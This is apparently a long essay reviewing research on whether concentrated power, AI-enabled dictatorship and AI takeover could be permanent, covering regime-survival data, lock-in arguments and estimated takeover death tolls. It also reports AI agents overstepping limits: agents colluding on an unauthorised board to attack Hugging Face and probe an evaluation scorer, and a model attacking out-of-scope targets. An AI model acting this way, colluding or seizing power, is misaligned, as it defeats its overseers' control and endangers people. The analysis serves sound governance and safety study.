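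This is a fair reply to Howard and Belrose, who have to compare restrictions with what would happen without them. But the reply assumes that concentrated power may be permanent, while the argument from irreversibility relies on people being able to undo it. If an obedient superintelligence could give ten people permanent control, extinction is not the only irreversible outcome, and irreversibility alone cannot show that preventing extinction should come first. A defender who uses both arguments has to say which kinds of power are permanent.

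The argument from irreversibility can consistently support a treaty that halts AI development. The power governments would gain from the treaty might be reversible, because it would not rest on superintelligence. The treaty would also prevent a concentration of power that does rest on superintelligence and might therefore be permanent. Hadshar's view fits this argument, since she would not worry about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its present level. A halt would then be a reversible concentration of power that lowers the risk of both extinction and permanent tyranny. This argument is more persuasive than simply comparing extinction with tyranny, but it needs evidence that governments give back such powers when the danger has passed.

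Carlsmith accepts that a halt could give countries time to protect their checks and balances, but he finds it "quite unobvious" whether some kinds of restraint would raise or lower the risk of concentrated power. He also thinks people in AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that restraint could give authoritarian countries time to catch up.

### Whether governments give such powers back

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. In *Locked Down*, a 2026 essay on treating AI as a matter of national security, Leicht also wants power divided between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outsiders.

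Sunset clauses have a mixed record. In 2001 the US Congress set an end date for sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020, after several extensions. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 was due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2000. But most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired on time in 2022, and Congress let the American ban on assault weapons expire in 2004.

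These cases suggest that a temporary power is more likely to end when it burdens many people or an organised industry, and when the danger has visibly passed. AI companies would have the money and the motive to press to end a halt. But a successful halt would produce little evidence that the danger was over, as Barnett argued, and surveillance of a few thousand researchers would hardly affect most voters.

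General emergency powers are more worrying. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney (2021), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to become less democratic under a state of emergency. Some of those countries may have declared an emergency because they were already in trouble, so the figure does not measure the effect of the powers alone. Individual cases vary widely:

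- Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in India in 1975, called an election in 1977 and lost it. The next government made emergencies harder to declare.
- France ended its two-year state of emergency in 2017, after writing several of the powers into ordinary law.
- Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and every American president since has renewed it. It mainly supports sanctions, and most Americans have probably never noticed it.
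- Egypt's emergency law ran from 1981 to 2012 and helped Hosni Mubarak to stay in power for almost all of that time. The government declared another emergency in 2017.

Democracies often keep some of these powers without becoming tyrannies, but rulers can use them to stay in office for decades.

Arms-control inspectors have usually been easier to get rid of. American and Soviet inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended on schedule in 2001. The UN Security Council closed its weapons inspectorate for Iraq in 2007, and North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in 2002. Inspectors have no army, so they can stay only while the host government allows it or stronger governments insist. Under the AI treaty, the United States or China could probably leave whenever it chose. Smaller countries might not be able to if both powers wanted the inspections to continue.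 Inspectors can also serve other purposes. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that their spies had worked under cover in the UN inspections of Iraq.

The closest precedent for banning AI research is probably the American law that restricts information about nuclear weapons. Congress passed the first version in 1946, and the restrictions still apply eighty years later. The United States has remained a democracy throughout, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that governments can ban a dangerous technology without becoming totalitarian. The restrictions' persistence counts against the idea that governments give such powers back, but nuclear weapons remain dangerous, so this law can't show what governments would do once a danger had passed.

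The AI safety laws in force in late 2026 grant much smaller powers than any of the critics describe. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must notify the European Commission about models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models, tell a company to withdraw one and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. California makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. China reviews chatbots before companies offer them to the public, but mainly to control what they say. None of these laws requires a licence to train a model, limits how much computing a company may own or restricts what researchers may publish.

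## How regimes have ended, and what advanced AI would change

The claim that people can undo concentrated power rests partly on history, and political scientists have tallied how dictatorships end. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) lists 280 autocratic regimes that held power between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people.

Geddes and colleagues define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who can influence them. A regime can therefore outlive its leader. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle, so their presidencies count as one regime. Iran was undemocratic both before and after 1979, but clerics replaced the shah's court, so that counts as two regimes. A regime ends when an opponent wins a competitive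 election and takes office, when a different group seizes power by force, or when the rulers change the rules so much that leaders can come from a different group.

By this definition, the median regime lasted 14 years. Monarchies were the most durable type, with about a 2% chance of ending in any given year, and military juntas were among the least durable, with about a 13% chance. Dictators lasted about seven years on average before someone ousted them, and the regime survived the ouster about half the time.

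Countries also often remain unfree after a regime ends. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, as the shah's did, and fewer than a quarter of all changes of leader led to democracy. The median time a country stays undemocratic, regardless of who rules it, is 28 years on one widely used measure and 23 on another. These longer figures are the relevant ones for judging whether people can undo concentrated power, because replacing one dictatorship with another doesn't undo it.

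Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to coups, uprisings, rebels or foreign armies became democracies, compared with nearly three quarters of those that ended through an election or a change of rules from inside. Geddes and colleagues did not control for other differences between the countries, so force may not be what made democracy less likely. But the pattern is discouraging for the most extreme concentrations of power, because more than 80% of personal dictatorships, in which one person controls policy and appointments, ended by force. Their leaders had good reason to cling to power, since 69% ended up in exile, in prison or dead after losing office. Someone who ruled through AI would have the same reason to hold on to power and better means of doing so.

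### Democracies that decline and recover

Countries that have only recently lost their democracy do better. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) used scores from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that rates how democratic countries are. They looked for "democratic turnarounds", in which a substantial move away from democracy leads to a move back within five years of its end. They found 98 of these in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022. Of all declines since 1900, 48% turned around in this way, as did 70% of those in the last thirty years. In 93% of the turnarounds, democracy returned to its earlier level or rose above it.

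Countries could recover even after democracy had broken down completely. Of the 44 turnarounds that began in a democracy, 39 passed through a period of autocracy, and almost all of those countries became democracies again.

The definition leaves out slow recoveries. Ghana began to democratise in 1992, but the researchers don't count this as a turnaround from the coup of 1981, because by then the new rulers had governed for over a decade and reshaped its institutions. The average time from the start of a decline to a turnaround was about five years. The record suggests that people often reverse a loss of democracy quickly, and that regimes that survive those first years are harder to remove.

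Others doubt that the recoveries last. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, finds that almost all the countries that have gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994 failed to sustain the recovery. It attributes this partly to new governments being tempted to keep the powers their predecessors took. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution*, found that only four of the 25 countries that have slid away from democracy since 1990 had reversed the decline. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues opened their paper with Zambia, where an opposition victory in 2021 ended several years of decline. Two years after that paper, in *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues described Zambia as backsliding again.

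The same report counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. Democracy was declining in 44 countries and improving in 18, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. These figures don't show that autocracy is more stable than democracy. *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, by Chong and Gradstein, uses V-Dem data from 1900 to 2024 and finds that autocracy's apparent advantage in durability largely disappears after allowing for the historical make-up of the sample.

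Every regime in these studies existed alongside other countries. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule after twelve years, and Vietnam's army drove out the Khmer Rouge. Outsiders also kept dictators in power. Geddes and colleagues found that the number of dominant-party dictatorships fell by about half at the end of the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow had less reason to support them. A world regime would have no foreign enemies or patrons, and there has never been one to study. Soviet rule ended with richer and freer countries next door, so we can't tell from it what would have happened without them.

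### The arithmetic of persistence

If a regime has the same chance *p* of ending every year, the chance that it lasts *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A median lifespan of 14 years corresponds to a *p* of about 5%. The table shows how quickly the chance of lasting rises as *p* falls.

| Chance of ending each year | Median life | Regimes that last 50 years | Regimes that last 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
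| 13% | 5 years | 0.1% | practically none |
| 5% | 14 years | 8% | practically none |
| 2% | 34 years | 36% | two in a billion |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 78% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 95% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99.5% | 90% |

Real regimes don't face a constant risk, but the table helps to separate two worries. To make a thousand-year regime likely, AI would have to cut the yearly risk of collapse from 5% to around 0.01%, a factor of 500. If AI removed only nine tenths of the risk, the remaining 0.5% a year would still bring down almost every regime within a thousand years. A single cause of collapse that AI left in place would be enough to do this if it carried the same 0.5% yearly risk.

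For the people living under a regime, though, cutting its chance of ending each year from 5% to 0.5% would be a disaster, because the regime's chance of lasting another 50 years would rise from 8% to 78%.

A small probability of extreme durability also matters a lot. Suppose there is a one in five chance that AI lowers a regime's yearly risk of falling to 0.01%, and that otherwise the risk stays at 5%. A new regime then has about an 18% chance of lasting a thousand years, even though its yearly risk most likely stays at 5%. So someone can reasonably worry about permanent tyranny without being confident that AI would make it possible.

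### Four causes of collapse

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed argument that AI could lower the risk that far. It goes through four reasons governments have fallen and explains why each might no longer apply.

The first cause Finnveden and colleagues give is foreign intervention. Foreign armies can invade, and prosperous neighbours can undermine a regime by example. Japan had almost given up guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government that covered everyone would remove this cause, because there would be no outsiders. This doesn't depend on AI, though AI might help one power become strong enough to set up such a government. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one.

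Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors may have other ideas. Medicine might end ageing, and an AI system could last indefinitely if its owners kept copies in many places. It is unclear how much this would matter. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators lose power long before old age would remove them. If AI protected them from coups and revolts, however, death would be the main limit left on their rule, and removing it would matter much more than Sandberg's average suggests.

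New technology can change which values do well. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Such changes would stop if a civilisation had invented everything important. Finnveden and colleagues think these changes might stop mattering well before then, because a government with an overwhelming lead and as many loyal AI workers as it wanted would not lose that lead to a group whose only advantage was values better suited to the new technology.

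The remaining cause is rebellion, which can succeed if the regime's own supporters join the rebels or stand aside, or if the rebels are strong enough to defeat those who oppose them. In Tunisia in 2011, soldiers and officials who had served the dictator helped move the country towards democracy after he fled. AI soldiers and officials who shared the regime's aims would not change sides. Rebels would then have to beat the regime's forces outright, which Finnveden and colleagues consider implausible if the gap in power were large enough.

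### Copying values, carrying them out and policing the rest

These answers depend on AI preserving the regime's aims exactly, acting on them faithfully and dealing with everyone who disagreed.

Preserving information is the easiest part. Computers can store several copies of the same data and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of an error before the next check, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03% with three copies, one in 100,000 with five, and one in 80 million with nine. Finnveden and colleagues would keep the copies in different parts of the world, so that no earthquake or asteroid of ordinary size could destroy them all.

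But people can reinterpret a text that hasn't changed, as judges do with old constitutions. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing minds. When a new kind of dilemma arose, the regime could start a fresh copy of an AI system that had learned its founders' views in detail, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. It could brief many copies in different ways and compare their answers, to check that the briefing hadn't determined the ruling. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the regime could stop its systems from encountering it. It could even halt philosophy and technology altogether.

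To act faithfully, the AI systems would have to be aligned. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this, but Finnveden and colleagues think a regime would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. Human-level systems would be enough, and they wouldn't have to outperform unaligned rivals, because the regime could ban those. It could therefore use slow and expensive methods. It could also reset systems to a tested state, have several do the same job, and use fresh copies to monitor those that had been learning for a long time.

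To police everyone else, the regime could in principle assign a loyal AI system to each person. The paper estimates that hardware with about the computing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world produces. Human-level surveillance of everyone would therefore require much cheaper computing, which the paper expects. It reports that the price of computing has historically fallen between six and 300 times per decade. A 300-fold fall would reduce the cost to about $2.3 trillion a year, somewhat less than the world now spends on its armed forces.

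According to Finnveden and colleagues, a regime with advanced AI would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons, setting up a rival of similar strength or settling beyond its reach in space. It might let people say what they liked, because critics couldn't persuade its AI soldiers. It could therefore last indefinitely while looking fairly tolerant.

### What the argument assumes

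Finnveden and colleagues assume AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and a regime that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They conclude that such a regime could probably last for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They accept that it might meet a stronger alien civilisation, and that the universe will eventually run out of usable energy.

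They mostly argue about what is feasible and say little about what is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution they could never change, and perhaps most people would reach similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough.

They consider the arguments about storing information and defeating opponents solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would keep the same aims while learning about a changing world. They know of no convincing reason why AI systems couldn't do this, but they admit that they can't rule out every way aims might drift. They are most confident that aims would stay the same in a society on Earth that accepts complete stagnation, since it would rarely face anything new.

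### Caplan's estimate

In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He called the estimate guesswork.

His conditional estimates are more informative. He puts the chance of lasting totalitarianism at 0.1% if the number of independent countries never falls, and at 25% if a single world government replaces them. This fits his reading of the twentieth century, in which totalitarian states softened after their founders died and their officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier.

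Caplan was writing before modern AI, and he worried about technologies such as life extension and genetic screening for personality. He thought governments might breed for obedience if they controlled the screening. A population's obedience would matter less if AI did the work of police and soldiers. His 25% might therefore be too low for a world government equipped with AGI, although he had no way to calculate the original figure.

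### Rivals, drift and new inventions

Some people who take lock-in seriously consider it one of the weaker parts of the case for worrying about AI. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), he admitted that his discussion of lock-in was thin and replied to a criticism by Robin Hanson.

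Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most of the things that have made societies change, including death, natural disasters and rulers' ignorance of what their subjects are doing. The exception is competition between societies, because a government that controls everything inside its borders can still lose a war, and better technology helps the attackers too.

He suggests three ways in which this competition might end:

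- The first country to automate research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, and nobody could then challenge it.
- The major powers might see that danger coming and divide up the galaxy by treaty.
- Settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill also suggests.

Each is possible, but the first requires AI progress to speed up enormously, the second requires a treaty that nobody ever breaks, and the third would not help a regime on Earth. Karnofsky said he was far from confident in his reasoning.

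Continued competition might not give people back their freedom. Karnofsky describes a future in which rival societies are under such pressure that the most aggressive and hard-working digital beings populate most of the galaxy. No ruler would have locked anything in, and any particular tyranny might fall, but ordinary people would have no more say than before.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) doubts that AI would keep stable values even if it never died. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change. Software doesn't age as bodies do, but it "consistently rots". He also thinks a takeover by one power is unlikely, because it would take a very sudden leap in AI capability. He can easily imagine immortal rivals continuing to compete.

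Finnveden and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of value drift. Firms change partly because they replace their staff, whereas a regime could keep restarting the same AI official. Software mostly stops working because people change the machines and programs around it, so a regime could prevent this by freezing the rest of the world's technology. These measures would work only for a regime that is already dominant. One with rivals would have to keep updating its systems, and each update could change its values.

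Hanson's larger worry is that people will create the dominant power themselves, out of fear of competition. MacAskill had suggested that the world might need institutions strong enough to stop any one country or ideology from taking over. Hanson replied that powers able to limit competition between countries might produce the lock-in they were meant to prevent.

New inventions might also upset any balance before a regime had time to secure itself. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up both technology and politics, so that people could live through a great deal of turmoil in a single year. If politics ran ten times as fast, a regime with a 5% risk of falling per year at the old pace would have a 40% risk per calendar year, and fewer than one in a hundred such regimes would last a decade. However, Finnveden and colleagues argue that rulers in so much danger would have to put great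 effort into stability just to survive for their natural lifetimes, and that making the regime last much longer might then take little extra effort.

Finnveden and colleagues' main uncertainty about attacks by opponents is computer security. They suggest that some hacks might cause worldwide problems if power were centralised enough, but not in a more decentralised world. Their arithmetic for copying works only if errors are independent, but identical software has identical flaws. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours, even though they were spread around the world. A regime could reduce this risk by using several differently designed AI systems, but those systems would be more likely to disagree about what its founders wanted.

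### AI in the hands of present rulers

Evidence that AI already helps rulers comes mainly from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly three million government purchasing contracts with records of about 9,000 protests and other incidents of unrest. After unrest in an area, local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology, and areas that had bought more had less unrest later. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software for both government and commercial customers. The economists concluded that autocracy and AI innovation could strengthen each other.

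In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy such technology from China, especially in years of unrest. These purchases coincided with declines in the quality of the buyers' institutions. This may be because surveillance helps rulers dismantle checks on their power, or because rulers who already meant to dismantle them also wanted the technology.

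Surveillance may also make rulers less generous. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu Xu (2021) studied the spread of an earlier Chinese police database and found that local governments with better surveillance arrested more political activists and spent less on public services. A ruler who can identify opponents needs to deal only with those few, instead of keeping everybody reasonably content. This is an early and limited form of the problem Hadshar expects when rulers no longer need people's work.

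None of this shows that AI makes regimes last longer. The AI-tocracy study measured local unrest, and the Chinese Communist Party had already survived far more serious challenges without facial recognition. Surveillance also can't stop every protest. In November 2022 crowds in several Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions, and the government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks. The police used phone data to trace participants. Syria had one of the most feared secret police forces in the world, and in 2014 Geddes and colleagues described the fate of its regime as undecided. The Assad family held on for another ten years, but its soldiers would no longer fight when rebels took the country in an eleven-day offensive that ended in December 2024.

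Finnveden and colleagues think AI could prevent the kind of collapse that happened in Syria. Cameras only help a ruler identify opponents, and today's rulers still need people to arrest them. So the evidence from China concerns a tool that may modestly reduce the risk to a regime, and it doesn't show whether AI could replace the soldiers.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI soldier or police officer would have to carry out its rulers' orders without exceeding them, even when nobody was checking. The leading AI systems of 2026 don't do this reliably.

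In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, investigated the attack. Its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

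Greater capability has not stopped AI models from acting outside their assigned limits. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked software suppliers that were outside its assigned targets (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. Later in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

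The Hugging Face case is a particular problem for the idea that AI systems could keep each other loyal. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could take a majority vote among many systems to outvote the few whose aims had drifted. But 700 of the 1,200 agents is 58%, so a vote among them might well have approved the attack. The agents could talk to one another, so their errors weren't independent. A regime would try to prevent that by keeping its supervisors separate, but OpenAI had also intended to keep its agents apart.

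This might not deter rulers. The agents went too far in pursuit of a task but were not trying to overthrow anyone, and rulers have often tolerated police who overstepped in the same way. OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing, contained them and paused some of its training. A government could take similar precautions while human officers remained in command, and could give AI systems only the duties in which mistakes would do little harm. It might also reduce the problem by training its systems on years of police work, though nobody has shown that this would be enough.

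The incidents don't refute *AGI and Lock-in*, which assumes that someone has solved alignment. They are evidence that nobody has solved it yet, and so that no ruler could build such a regime today. But they give little reason to hope that disobedient machines would protect people from a dictator, because Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world if alignment fails and companies keep building more capable systems.

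Progress on alignment would therefore make it less likely that AI systems kill or displace everyone, but it would also give a ruler soldiers who never refuse an order. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose might end just as it became feasible for a human ruler to hold power permanently. That is a strong reason for governments to deal with concentrated power before they lift the halt.

### What would settle the question

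More data on past dictatorships won't settle whether AI could make one permanent. To be 95% confident that a kind of regime has less than a 0.01% chance of ending each year, researchers would need about 30,000 years of observation with no collapses. The data set of Geddes and colleagues covers 4,587 years of autocratic rule, counting each country separately, and contains many collapses. A 30,000-year record would also come far too late for anyone living under the regime.

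Evidence about the smaller changes will arrive sooner. Researchers could update the survival data beyond 2010 and compare autocracies that bought AI surveillance with similar ones that didn't. They would have to allow for frightened rulers being more likely to buy it. If the yearly risk of a regime ending had dropped from 5% to 2%, the share of regimes lasting half a century would rise from 8% to 36%. That would make concentrated power much harder to undo within a lifetime, even if no regime lasted a thousand years.

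We could learn more about the extreme case by testing AI systems. Developers can run thousands of copies at once, feed them new information for long periods and measure how often their aims change. They can also test whether supervisors from one company catch misbehaviour by systems from another. If aims still drifted after years of work on the problem, a permanent regime would be harder to build, but AI takeover would also remain a serious danger. If aims held steady, the main technical reason to doubt that lock-in is possible would be gone.

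The rest depends on politics. If several countries had AI of roughly equal strength for a decade or more after AGI arrived, each regime would still have rivals and its subjects might still have somewhere to flee, as in the past. It would then be relevant to compare Caplan's estimates for a divided world and a united one. Within a country, the most useful thing to watch would be how many people the government needs in order to arrest its opponents, fire on a crowd or cancel an election. As long as it needs hundreds of thousands, enough of them may refuse, as Syria's soldiers did. Governments can decide now to keep people in those jobs, and an opposition could check whether they had done so.

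## Whether an AI catastrophe would leave nothing to recover

Nobody can undo extinction, but people might still recover from an AI catastrophe, because it might not kill everyone. The phrase covers at least three outcomes:

- Every human being dies. Nobody remains to recover anything, although AI systems or some later species might build a civilisation of their own.
- People survive, but AI systems control the world. The survivors might keep their families, languages and knowledge. To regain control, they would have to defeat or persuade rulers more capable than they are.
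- A disaster kills most people, and nothing stops the rest from rebuilding. The survivors could eventually recover their numbers, technology and self-government, though not the dead.

How far the argument from irreversibility applies to AI therefore depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is to kill everyone.

### Disasters that leave survivors

If a disaster today killed 99% of people, as in Parfit's war, about 80 million would survive, roughly the population of Germany. If their numbers then grew by 1% a year, they would reach eight billion again after about 460 years. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, considers humanity fairly resilient even to shocks that kill the vast majority of people.

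The recovery might be incomplete, though. Those who study life after a catastrophe have rarely looked beyond whether the survivors would eventually recover, according to *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*. The essay measures a disaster by how much it lowers humanity's chance of ever flourishing, as a share of the loss from extinction. Suppose that chance is 50% now and would be 40% after civilisation had collapsed and been rebuilt. The collapse would then be a fifth as bad as extinction. The chance might be lower because, for example, the survivors had less coal and oil within easy reach and still had the weapons that caused the collapse.

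Survivors could recover from a war or a pandemic that people started with the help of AI. Recovery from an AI takeover is less likely, because the AI systems would still be there when the survivors tried to rebuild.

### Why AI systems might spare people

Replying to Hutchinson, William MacAskill denied that AI safety is about preventing extinction in the sense that matters to longtermists. He thought that if AI systems disempower humanity, the human species would more likely than not last beyond 2100, and he put the probability at perhaps 80% or more.

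His main reason is that keeping people alive would take very few resources. He estimates that current civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and the species could survive on a tiny fraction of that. The figure is plausible, since the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. AI systems could take power without killing everyone, so people would survive if a tiny fraction of those systems cared about them very slightly. Those systems might spare people out of concern, nostalgia or scientific curiosity, or to keep a promise made to win human allies.

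MacAskill also estimated a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 would stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He thinks AI systems that took over would settle the stars themselves, and that if a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve. He estimated a more than 50% chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation, though his estimate would be lower for events whose effects people could predict.

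The 1% figure covers only outcomes in which no civilisation from Earth has a future. It would not include a case where AI systems killed every human being and then filled the galaxy. Someone who cares mainly about people can therefore accept the figure and still think human extinction quite likely.

Others in the discussion disagreed about the human death toll. Tristan Katz said there were quite compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result of disempowerment. Linch expected a takeover to kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%. There is good reason to expect one extreme or the other, because people who saw AI systems making the Earth uninhabitable would fight back, and if they lost, the AI systems would have a motive to kill the survivors.

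### Estimates of the death toll

Ryan Greenblatt made a more detailed estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published in 2025 by Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems. He guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all living people on average, with around a 25% chance of human extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

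His definition of death includes some things that leave a person's body alive, such as rewiring someone's brain without consent so that they become a very different person. But he counts a takeover as extinction only if it causes the death of every human being within 300 years.

He considers three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases where everyone does |
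| AI systems that want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About a quarter of people on average, if industrial expansion doesn't kill everyone |

Industrial expansion is the largest danger in his estimate. AI systems with all the power and no reason to spare people would eventually kill them as a side effect, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for materials. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and require well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach.

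Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AI systems would have at least a small motive to save people from industrial expansion. They might care slightly about people, or expect a reward from someone who does, such as aliens they meet later. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI systems might be too impatient, be racing one another or never get round to it. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and saves people. A stronger motive, which he considers about 30% likely, would improve people's chances further.

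The extinction estimate depends heavily on the 85%. One reader put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, mainly because developers who had managed to make AI care about real people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Greenblatt holds that AI systems that didn't care at all would kill everyone, so if the reader is right, the chance of extinction is at least 85%.

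In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, another reader argued that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. A shopper who much prefers peaches to apples may buy only peaches. If sparing the Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, AI systems might like people and still prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a kind of concern that makes someone give up a small share of their resources however rich they become. He said that people often have this concern, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He later put the chance that AI systems would care this much for people's own sake at about 35%, and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%.

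Readers also disagreed about how much killing the takeover itself would involve. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a LessWrong post, asks "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" An AI system only slightly stronger than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AI. If robots could already do the necessary work, a virus that killed nearly everyone would remove those worries. Greenblatt pointed out that coups often kill surprisingly few people, but coup leaders usually want a population to rule and AI systems might not. His better reply was that mass killing by AI systems that were still weak might provoke a response that stopped them, while systems strong enough to survive that response might have little need to kill anyone.

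Greenblatt doesn't think his estimates should much change what people do. Even if everyone survived, an AI takeover would end human control and probably make the future much worse. That is a good reason to prevent a takeover, but if people survived it, extinction couldn't be what made it permanent.

### When AI rulers keep people alive

If AI systems take over and keep people alive, the result is an extreme concentration of power in which the rulers aren't human. MacAskill and Assadi, writing for Forethought, imagine an AI that conserves *Homo sapiens* "as we have done with giant pandas". They count this as an existential catastrophe even though humans survive. The number of wild pandas has risen since the 1980s, but only because people decided to protect them. Under AI rule, the human population might also recover without people regaining any control.

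AI rule might still be permanent, but most of the technical reasons for thinking so apply equally to a human dictator with obedient AI. Anyone who concludes from these reasons that people could never escape AI rulers has to explain why people could escape the dictator. Someone who expects the dictator's regime to drift or break down should also expect AI rule to change, though not necessarily in people's favour.

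Human and AI rulers would still probably want different things. Hutchinson points out that people tend to have goals for which other people are useful, whereas an AI system's goals might have no place for people. The two dangers can also combine. In a reply to Hutchinson's post, Bella suggested that a totalitarian government might hand more control to AI to stay in power, making it easier for AI systems to take over.

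MacAskill asked people at a February 2026 meeting on existential security to rank problems by priority. They put AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they might not be representative. The ranking also reflected which work most needed another capable person, so it doesn't show that they thought a human dictator would be worse than an AI one.

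### Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asks whether it would be worse for one person or a small group to use AI to seize the world than for AI systems to seize it for themselves. He calls the work a rough research note and says he is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

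Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution and ordinary life often reward people for selfishness and sometimes for cruelty, whereas AI developers try to reward only good behaviour and can watch their systems much more closely than society can watch anyone. The AI systems of early 2025 also seemed to him kinder, more patient and more honest than most people.

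But those who seize the world would not be a random sample of humans or AIs. If AI systems took over, their developers must have at least partly failed to align them. Like MacAskill, Davidson expects a human who took over to be worse than most people, and he thinks AI is less likely to be vengeful or sadistic.

People know much less about the values of future AI systems than about those of other people. Suppose values are scored so that higher scores are better, people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those who score below −1 seize power, human rulers will average about −1.5 and AI rulers about −2.8. AI rulers would then have worse values than human rulers, even though AI systems have better values on average.

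Davidson doubts that takeover selects for bad values this neatly. He thinks the decision to seize power depends mostly on whether someone respects the law and other people's freedom, and less on what they want in the long run. An AI system might take over because it cares about human welfare and thinks it could do better. If willingness to seize power were unrelated to the scores, rulers would have the same average score as others of their kind, and AI rulers would have the better average. The comparison therefore depends on how closely the two are related, which nobody knows for future AI systems.

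He also thinks it matters a great deal that AI rulers would be competent. They should be less likely than people to make catastrophic mistakes with threats or dangerous new technology, although a human ruler could avoid many of these mistakes by taking advice from AI.

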